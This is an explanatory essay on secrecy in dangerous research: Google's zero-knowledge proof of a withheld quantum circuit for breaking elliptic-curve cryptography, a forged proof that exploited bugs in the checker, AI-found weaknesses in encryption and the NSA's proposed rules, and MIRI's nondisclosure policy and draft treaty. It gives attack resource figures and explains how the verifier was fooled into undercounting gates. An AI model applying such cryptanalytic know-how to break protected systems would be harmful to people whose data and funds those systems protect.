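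## Google's quantum attack of 2026, proved but not shown

Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for its loss curve. Eight months earlier, at the end of March 2026, Google Quantum AI and co-authors at Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation announced a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer computing resources. They kept the method secret but published the resources it would need, with a zero-knowledge proof so that outsiders didn't have to take the claim on trust. An outsider matched the method in about two months.

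### What the attack would break

Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs as RSA and Diffie–Hellman key exchange, with keys nearly ten times shorter. It protects web connections, private messages, electronic passports and software updates, and Bitcoin owners use it to sign payments. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) focuses on cryptocurrencies because a thief who forges one signature can take the money, and no bank can reverse the payment.

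Bitcoin's curve consists of pairs of numbers (x, y) for which y² = x³ + 7, counting only remainders after division by a 256-bit prime. With 17 as the prime, the point P = (1, 5) is on the curve, because 5² and 1³ + 7 both leave 8. Two different points R and A add up to a third point (x, y):

λ = (y<sub>R</sub> − y<sub>A</sub>) / (x<sub>R</sub> − x<sub>A</sub>)

x = λ² − x<sub>R</sub> − x<sub>A</sub> and y = λ(x<sub>A</sub> − x) − y<sub>A</sub>

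(Adding a point to itself needs a different formula for λ.) Repeatedly adding P gives 2P = (2, 10), 3P = (5, 9), 4P = (12, 1) and 5P = (12, 16). If Alice's private key is 5, her public key is (12, 16). An attacker who sees (12, 16) has to work out how many copies of P add up to it. This is easy when the prime is 17, but an ordinary computer would take far too long with a 256-bit prime. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve this problem.

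Most of the work in Shor's attack is adding points, and the hardest part of that is the division in λ. To add 3P and 2P, for example, Alice has to divide −1 by 3. Since 3 × 6 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 6, which gives −6, or 11 modulo 17. Finding the 6 is quick with small numbers, but doing the same with 256-bit numbers takes a lot of computation on a quantum computer.

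### What the two cost figures mean

A quantum circuit is a list of operations, called gates, to perform on quantum bits, or qubits. It is more like a program than a piece of wiring. Google gave its cost in two units:

- **Logical qubits** measure how much memory the attack needs. Real qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine hundreds of physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit.
- **Toffoli gates** largely determine how long the attack takes. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and it is slow and expensive to perform reliably.

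Designers can use fewer qubits by using more gates, or the reverse. Google reported one version of the full attack with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and far more qubits. Another design needed only 1,100 qubits, but more than 100 billion gates.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the faster version in about 18 minutes. Half of the work doesn't depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish about nine minutes after seeing the key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect one before it went through. Nobody has such a machine. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that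 the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits.

The circuit that Google kept secret performs a single point addition. The low-memory version uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack needs 28 such additions, each with about 200,000 extra gates to look up points the attacker has calculated beforehand. The total is about 81 million gates, within the published limit of 90 million.

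### How to prove a secret circuit

Google proved that it had the point-addition circuit in these steps:

1. The team wrote and published a program that tests circuits. It accepts only a type of circuit that an ordinary computer can simulate.
2. The team gave the program the secret circuit. The program calculated a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, which the team published. This committed them to one circuit, because nobody can feasibly make a different one with the same fingerprint.
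3. The program used the circuit file to generate 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs. Any change to the circuit would change the tests, so the designers could not easily prepare for particular ones.
4. The program simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and Toffoli gates.
5. All of this ran inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that records each step of a program and turns the record into a short proof that the program ran correctly.
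6. The team published the proof with the cost limits. Anyone can check it without seeing the circuit.

The idea of generating the tests from the circuit comes from Fiat and Shamir, who replaced Bob's coin toss in their identification scheme with a hash function. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99<sup>9,024</sup>, or about 2<sup>−130</sup>. Shor's attack still works if a small share of the additions go wrong, so the team did not need to prove that the circuit was perfect.

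The proof revealed a little about the design, such as that it handles the key in blocks, but earlier designs already did this. The proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so anyone with a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

### Why Google withheld the circuit

The same team had published its earlier attacks on RSA in full. Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computers are now close enough to being a threat that researchers should stop publishing detailed attacks. People who find a software flaw usually keep the details private until there is a patch, but replacing the cryptography in a financial system takes years, and some of it may never be replaced. About 1.7 million bitcoins sit at old addresses that expose their public keys, and many of the owners have probably lost the private keys needed to move them.

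Keeping the attack's computing requirements secret as well would have been dangerous, because people who overestimate them may put off preparing for an attack. An unsupported claim could also panic investors, so the team wanted a proof.

Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had "engaged with the U.S. government" before publishing. They did not name an agency or describe its advice. Google seems to have engaged with the government voluntarily, months before the NSA proposed rules for weaknesses that AI finds in encryption.

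Craig Gidney, who designed the circuit, recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he made the discovery about a year before June 2026 and meant to publish it as usual, but met resistance. The proof was a compromise, and the team did not expect the secret to last the year. When the paper came out, Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, also doubted that the secret would last, since other groups might soon find the circuit once they knew it existed.

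### The forged proof

Within about two weeks, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits had produced a proof with better figures than Google's. It appeared to show a point addition with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates at all, which is impossible. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that he exploited two bugs in Google's testing program:

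- The program did not check that every instruction in a circuit file was valid. Ryan found invalid instructions that made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. His circuit really used nearly 6 million.
- The program let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output. This can erase a bit, which real quantum gates of this kind cannot do, so Ryan could build his circuit from ordinary computer logic.

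Google corrected the program and issued new proofs by 15 April. The forgery meant that the original proof was no longer good evidence for Google's figures, but it did not show that the figures were wrong.

Ryan could find the bugs because Google had published the testing program with good documentation. This is how Kerckhoffs's principle is supposed to work, and the circuit stayed secret. But the episode also shows a weakness of proving a result instead of showing it, because specialists can judge a published circuit directly, while a zero-knowledge proof also requires them to trust a large amount of software. Until Google fixed the bugs, someone could have used them to announce a false breakthrough and frighten cryptocurrency owners.

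### Schrottenloher's reconstruction

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of his own, with the code to build them. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, compares them with Google's. These are the figures for one point addition:

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
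| Google, low memory | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, low memory | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

His circuits need about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer gates. For the full attack, his low-memory version needs about 72 million Toffoli gates, compared with about 81 million for Google's.

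The main idea concerned the division step and came from an October 2025 paper by Gidney, Babbush and other members of the Google team about a quantum algorithm for a different purpose. The usual way to divide with remainders is Euclid's algorithm, which keeps subtracting one number from another until almost nothing is left. Earlier quantum circuits updated a second pair of numbers at the same time, which took up memory. The circuit in the 2025 paper first runs Euclid's algorithm on the main pair alone and keeps a short record of each choice it makes, using memory that becomes free as the numbers shrink. It then follows the record to calculate the answer.

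Schrottenloher added his own improvements. Each step of the algorithm has three possible outcomes, so three steps have 27, and he packed these into five bits instead of six. Bitcoin's prime is slightly less than a power of two, and he used this to simplify the arithmetic.

Gidney admits that the team knew its earlier papers gave the secret away. Circuits for different purposes use the same adders and multipliers, so an improvement to one usually helps the others. "To keep one secret, you have to keep another," he writes. The two months are a poor measure of how long a proof can protect a new idea, because the most important idea was already public. Google had been ahead for about a year, and its rivals caught up in the last two months of that year, once they knew what to look for.

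### Gidney's case against secrecy

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and concluded, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons why this kind of secrecy is likely to fail again.

Announcing a solution but keeping it secret makes people curious about the problem, an example of the Streisand effect. Gidney thinks wide attention could multiply the number of people working on a quantum computing problem by a hundred, because the field is so small.

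The results of ECDSA.Fail, a contest that opened in late May and invited anyone to improve a point-addition circuit, support him. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than 100 people took part, many of them using AI agents to write and test changes. By 26 July the best entry's score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, was less than half of Google's. The comparison is inexact because the contest set a slightly easier task, but when Long and colleagues adapted the winning design to fit the real attack more closely, it still needed only 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates. The leading entry on 12 November, cited in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), used 1,227 qubits and about 723,000 gates.

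The contest is weaker evidence of independent rediscovery, because its entrants built on Schrottenloher's design and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both Google's paper and the report on the contest. It does show that other people found Google's testing method useful. The organisers adopted the same kind of test, with 9,024 inputs generated from each circuit, so an AI agent could try a change and immediately find out whether it worked.

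This reason depends heavily on the field. AI already has many thousands of researchers, and its leading companies watch one another closely, so an announcement could redirect research but could hardly increase it a hundredfold. Testing a new way to train a large model is also much more expensive than simulating a circuit. A contest would be more dangerous if people could test the method on small models, as the Berkeley students did with DeepSeek's method.

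Knowing that a solution exists can help people find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Google's case is not a clean test of this idea, since Schrottenloher had Google's 2025 paper as well as its announcement. But the argument doesn't depend on the field being small, and the announcements of GPT-3 and o1 seem to have spurred rivals similarly.

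A zero-knowledge proof probably makes this problem worse, because it removes any doubt that the result is real and gives rivals an exact target. How much it helps them depends on how many approaches they would have to try and the resources each attempt requires. Knowing that IBM was withholding something about DES did not lead outsiders to differential cryptanalysis.

Criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to coerce into revealing the secret. Cryptographers call such coercion "rubber-hose cryptanalysis", after the idea of beating someone until they talk. The danger was small in this case because nobody could yet run the circuit.

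A dangerous AI recipe would be more tempting to thieves, because anyone with enough chips could use it at once. They could also hack the laboratory or hire its staff, which would be easier than violence. They already know which companies lead the field, so they would learn from a proof only that a particular company had a particular secret and that the secret was real.

Gidney's remark about having to keep other secrets may matter more for AI than any of these reasons. When DeepSeek published GRPO, few people outside the field had reason to think it important. A laboratory protecting a dangerous recipe might have to withhold harmless papers that used the same technique, and it would have to recognise them before it knew where the technique would lead.

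An AI laboratory could not easily copy Google's proof either. The virtual machine had to record billions of steps to test one small circuit, while training GPT-3 took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Proving a training run of that size in the same way is far beyond current methods. The laboratory could more easily prove how well a finished model performs, but that would not show how little computation it had used to train the model.

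### What defenders gained

Gidney calls the benefits of the proof negligible. That is fair if the alternative was to publish everything in March, since defenders would have received the same figures on the same day, but too harsh if the alternative was to say nothing. Banks, governments and cryptocurrency developers learned at once from Google's announcement that an attack might need far fewer qubits than they had assumed. They could also learn that it might take only nine minutes, so hiding public keys until the moment of payment would not fully protect Bitcoin users. They could start replacing their cryptography without seeing the circuit.

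The consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) argues in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved in Two Months* that security teams could rely on the figures only after Schrottenloher published circuits that anyone could examine. He overstates this a little, because the corrected proof was already strong evidence. But a team that had read about the forgery in April had good reason to want circuits it could inspect.

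Publishing the circuits also helped people reduce the resources the attack needs, which is part of what Google had feared. Most of the contest's progress came after Schrottenloher's paper and used his design. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that by October there was a point-addition circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's gate limit. If Google had published everything in March, these improvements might have arrived about two months sooner.

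A two-month delay is worth very little while the largest quantum computers have fewer than 100 logical qubits. It could be worth much more if somebody were about to finish a machine that could run the attack. But Gidney thinks that would be the worst time to publish a proof, because the people publishing it would be announcing that they alone knew how to run the attack with far fewer resources.

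## AI-found weaknesses in encryption and the NSA's proposed rules

Google told defenders which cryptography its attack would break and roughly what resources the attack would need. Two AI companies later used unreleased AI models to find weaknesses in encryption that people already rely on. In December 2026, the companies and the US government confirmed that these weaknesses exist and urged everyone to move to newer algorithms, but they disclosed much less than Google had and did not say which algorithms are weak. The NSA has also proposed rules on who may look for such weaknesses and who hears about them first.

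### The disclosures

The companies had been talking to the government in private since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

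On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They added that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat" and urged everyone who runs classified government systems to switch sooner to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

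The two descriptions are compatible, since a weakness that nobody can exploit widely today may still endanger information that must stay secret for decades. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for faster migration. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who was surprised that the NSA issued such a warning and called it "quite rare".

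Many people confused these discoveries with lattice research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Lattices are the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that adopted DES, responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this assurance seems to cover only the published lattice research.

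On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies gave the public only part of the picture:

| | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They exist, in some of the encryption that protects the internet | Which algorithms have them, and how serious they are |
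| The discovery | Two companies made discoveries separately, with unreleased models | The methods and the exact dates |
| The danger | There is no immediate threat to the public | How much computing power an attack would need |
| The remedy | The post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, so users should adopt them sooner | |

Google had backed its claim with a zero-knowledge proof, whereas here outsiders have to trust the people making the announcement. There is fairly good reason to believe the weaknesses are real. AI companies can benefit from making their models sound powerful, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, has no such interest. The NSA briefed the NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws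 'have always existed'*).

It is much harder to judge how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has explained whether they merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break an algorithm completely. Without an explanation, rumours spread that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and considered the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

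### The pauses and the proposed rules

The NSA also asked the companies to stop this line of research. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it, and that Google had nearly stopped its work in November. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Reuters published their account on 6 December, and it appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei is less certain that every company complied.

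*The New York Times* had already reported the request to OpenAI and Anthropic. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA also asked the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Soghoian writes that the NSA has "shut down" the research, but the press reports describe only a request.

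Reuters' sources described three rules that the NSA is considering and has shared with AI companies:

- **Security clearances.** People in the AI industry would need a clearance from the US government to do sensitive work on cryptography.
- **A first look.** The NSA would see any significant finding from AI-assisted code-breaking before others did.
- **Limits on customers.** Companies would restrict how far commercial users could use AI models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

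Anthropic and OpenAI are already doing some of what the last rule would require. They said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They have also restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends these rules to be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on sensitive government projects, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions.

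The laws the government used in earlier disputes fit these proposals poorly. The Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications, and a company that makes a mathematical discovery doesn't have to apply for a patent. The Commerce Department's export controls can restrict what a company shares with foreign staff, but they exempt published information. A rule requiring companies to get permission before publishing might also be an unlawful prior restraint. Daniel Bernstein made that argument about encryption code, but the courts never finally settled the question.

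The NSA may not need a new law to get companies to comply. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He names no models, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If it is true, a company that wants to release its next model on time has a strong reason to agree to the NSA's requests, whether or not they are legally binding.

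### Compared with the scheme of 1981

The NSA last sought an early look at other people's cryptography through the voluntary review scheme that the Public Cryptography Study Group approved in 1981. The new proposals would reach further in almost every respect:

| | Voluntary scheme, 1981 | Proposals, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Authors working in areas that the NSA named | AI company staff doing sensitive cryptography work, and the companies' customers |
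| What the NSA reviews | Manuscripts, when authors submit them to a journal | Any significant finding from AI-assisted code-breaking |
| Who may do the research | Anyone | For sensitive work, only people with a US clearance |
| What force it has | None, since authors could refuse to take part or ignore the NSA's requests | Unknown, but companies have already paused work at the NSA's request |
| How to appeal | To a committee of five people with clearances, whose advice bound nobody | No procedure reported |

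The 1981 scheme let researchers study whatever they liked and applied only once they had something to publish, whereas the clearance rule would apply before anyone had discovered anything. This would address the NSA's old fear of a "blockbuster" paper that its author never sent for review, at least if the discovery came from an American AI company. The conditions on Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant are a closer precedent, because they required him to report sensitive results immediately. But Adleman accepted them in return for public money, and AI companies pay for their own research.

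The NSA can also get cooperation more easily now, because it needs to persuade only the few companies whose models can do this work, whereas voluntary review relied on dozens of academics. This advantage will shrink as more companies develop equally capable models, and the NSA has no more authority over foreign researchers than it had in 1981.

A researcher with a clearance could see the NSA's secret evidence but might not be free to discuss it. The members of the 1981 study group could say whatever they thought in public, though they could not see the agency's evidence. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the new weaknesses have promised to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they spoke. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government.

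### Who should decide

In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He regards encryption as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it.

The NSA has not published its reasons for the pauses. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are largely responsible for their own security, and their work would become more valuable to a thief as they got closer to a working attack. Pausing could therefore reduce the danger even if the companies never intended to publish. VandeHei also considers the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test leading models and handle an unexpected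 crisis in encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI accept secrecy about their methods but resist limits on the research. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cite the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is consistent with Altman's position, since he can accept the government's right to decide and still want it to allow more research.

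Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. This is a strong objection to any plan that depends on keeping the weaknesses secret indefinitely. It is a weaker objection to a short pause, because a delay of several months could help if the most important systems changed their encryption in that time.

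A pause by American companies also does more harm the longer it lasts. One of Reuters' sources said it had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refers to the general ability of AI models, which the companies are still improving while their cryptography research is on hold, so it would be misleading to say that Anthropic has lost two-thirds of its lead. But the pause leaves less time to find out how far the weaknesses extend before a rival can investigate them too. The same source complained that the leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just when people most needed to understand weaknesses in older algorithms.

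The clearance rule would be especially hard on foreign researchers, whom American AI companies employ all over the world. The companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for Americans. Reuters' other source said that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them to read it. The rule could keep them away from documents and computers, but they would still remember what they had discovered, and they might take that knowledge to a foreign company if the rule led them to leave.

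The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects to the restrictions more generally. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that the restrictions could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, because researchers would find fewer vulnerabilities. Castro supports open research combined with responsible disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts also believe research controls would harm national security.

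Castro's historical examples raise the question of whether the NSA should be the first to learn of a weakness. Besides the Clipper chip, he cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating the random numbers used to make cryptographic keys. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken cryptography, including its influence on this standard, which NIST later withdrew. Learning of a weakness early would help the NSA warn defenders, but the agency could also use the weakness to spy on people who had not yet heard about it.

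The NSA's conduct in this case is somewhat reassuring, because it issued a public warning, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than even the companies expected. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies reported them. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new suggests that Britain's NCSC did not know, but an intelligence agency that had been using such a weakness would have good reason to keep quiet. Only people with access to classified information can answer Soghoian's question.

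### How long the secret can last

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others can do the same. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they found the same weakness, and they have not said. Whitehouse spoke of a single discovery, but that is only weak evidence that they did. If they found the same one, any laboratory that looks for it with a similar model probably has a good chance of finding it. If they found different ones, there may be many more, and a rival could break the same encryption without discovering the ones Anthropic and OpenAI are hiding.

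The two discoveries are less independent than they appear because Anthropic and OpenAI both have exceptionally capable models, a great deal of computing power, and researchers who read the same papers. Their success is poor evidence of what a company with weaker models could do. If they made their discoveries in August 2026, for example, a rival 90 days behind would have had models of similar ability by about November. A rival seven months behind, the average lag Epoch AI estimated for Chinese companies, would have them by about March 2027. These lags compare released models, so a rival may need longer to match the unreleased models used to find the weaknesses.

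The announcement may also help rivals find the weaknesses sooner. They now know that AI can help find weaknesses in the mathematics of commonly used encryption, and that these particular weaknesses are not in the post-quantum standards. André Schrottenloher reconstructed Google's secret circuits two months after Google announced them, though he could draw on an earlier paper that contained the main idea. Nobody outside the small group that knows the weaknesses can tell whether the published literature contains a similar clue to them.

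A rival that finds a weakness may not be able to use it. VandeHei's account suggests that an attack might still take a very large amount of computing power, which would at first limit the danger to governments and the largest companies. But the public may not learn when a rival has found the weakness, because a foreign intelligence agency would probably tell nobody.

The secret probably cannot last until everyone has changed their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Most organisations will take much longer. Under an order President Trump signed in June, federal agencies must protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by 2031. They have until 2035 to finish. NIST is preparing a faster timetable for retiring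 the older algorithms.

### What defenders can do without knowing the flaw

Organisations can start replacing their encryption without knowing which algorithm is weak, because the post-quantum standards use different mathematics. The NSA advises them to:

1. List everything that depends on cryptography, including digital signatures and the checks that devices make on their own built-in software.
2. Assess the risk to each system.
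3. Replace the encryption in the most important systems first, and require post-quantum methods in anything new they buy.

Long-lived equipment needs attention early. Many devices contain a chip that checks whether new software is genuine before installing it. If the checking method is fixed in the hardware and becomes insecure, the owner may have to replace the device. Systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum cryptography may be able to use a larger version of an established algorithm, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key, as a stopgap.

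The NSA also wants new systems to have cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms without replacing the equipment. That requires spare memory and processing power, since a future algorithm may need more of both. Anthropic's lattice papers did not break the new standards, but they show why agility is sensible, because somebody may one day find a serious flaw in those standards too. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats agility, rather than faith in any one algorithm, as the measure of readiness.

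Secrecy makes it harder to decide what to replace first. A hospital with several kinds of encryption cannot tell which has the flaw, so it may spend months replacing one that was safe. Soghoian fears a repeat of the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change can take important systems out of service, and he cites the recent failure at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the damage network changes can do.

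More specific advice would help, but it could also give the secret away. Outsiders have already tried to identify the weak algorithms from the list the NSA told operators to remove. Matishak and Martin caution that the NSA did not describe any algorithm on the list as broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems anyway.

Changing the encryption will not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it once they have the means. If one of the secret weaknesses leads to a practical attack on the algorithm that protected those messages, anyone who has both the messages and the attack could read them.

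## Non-disclosure policies and security levels for AI research

The NSA's proposed rules concern research on encryption. People who worry about AI have drawn up their own schemes for withholding research on it, some of them years earlier. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then based in Berkeley, adopted one of the strictest.

### MIRI's closed research programme

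MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In November 2018 it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Staff would keep results inside the institute unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about open publication.

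Soares was unsure whether a better understanding of alignment would also help people build dangerous systems. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which makes a result more trustworthy but does not make the computer faster. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could safely publish insights like interval arithmetic, but it could not tell in advance which kind it would find.

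Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. Soares and his colleagues had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would get out. Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, and Soares thought other researchers could likewise wait for a condensed version of MIRI's work.

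He expected the policy to hurt MIRI by making it harder to recruit, limiting criticism from outside scientists, and leaving donors struggling to judge its work. MIRI could still share a finding later with a selected group, but the longer it waited, the more likely someone else was to discover the same thing.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought a new foundation for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. He did not know whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

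Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most research this ambitious fails anyway. But outside critics might have helped with the question Soares could not answer. Malcolm Williamson was in a similar position at GCHQ when he came to doubt his own method. In 2018 OpenAI's Jack Clark told Axios that MIRI's decision would at least provide data on what happens when a research group takes such a step. Outsiders have learned little from it, because they still cannot see the technical work.

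### A treaty against dangerous research

MIRI now wants governments to restrict AI research everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American and Chinese export rules. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility.

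Hardware limits would not stay effective if research continued. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below two chips within two years. A single discovery can also reduce the computing needed by as much as several years of ordinary research. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced it about sevenfold.

The treaty would therefore restrict research on better general training methods, on training across scattered sites that inspectors could miss, and on more efficient AI chips. An international body would divide this research into two categories. Scientists could continue "controlled" research if they let the body monitor and review it. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish "banned" research, and anyone who made a banned discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel. The ban would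 be much stricter than partial disclosure, because it would keep the general idea secret as well as the technical details. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

Researchers could ask the body to clarify or move the boundary between the categories. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the American and Chinese governments could each veto the body's decisions. The body would have good reason to ban too much, because it could later lift a ban on something harmless but could not take back dangerous information it had allowed to be published.

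The boundary would be hard to draw. The draft restricts training methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing needed for superintelligence, but 23 successive improvements of 5 per cent each would compound to a threefold gain without any one of them looking dramatic. A different draft, *Article VIII*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any improvement in the capability or efficiency of the most advanced models. That would include all 23 improvements, but also a great deal of ordinary engineering.

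Enforcement would depend on watching people as well as chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) presents early work on checking compliance.

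The main precedent is the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The doctrine's legality is unsettled. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

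Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act and the arms-export rules on cryptography. The export rules did little to stop foreign experts from building strong ciphers, but a treaty that covered nearly every country would avoid that problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for one.

### Releasing part of a result

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, offers researchers a more flexible approach called "partial release". It borrows the idea from governments, which may release all, part or none of a classified document. A research team would decide separately whether to publish its findings, data, model and code. For example, it could publish code that trains a model on one chip but withhold the code that spreads the training across hundreds.

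The team would also decide when to publish and who could see the work first. It might wait until safeguards were ready, until a date set in advance, or until another group was about to publish something similar. Meanwhile, it could share the work with trusted academics under a contract. To claim credit later, it could publish a hash of the paper, much as Google did with its secret circuit.

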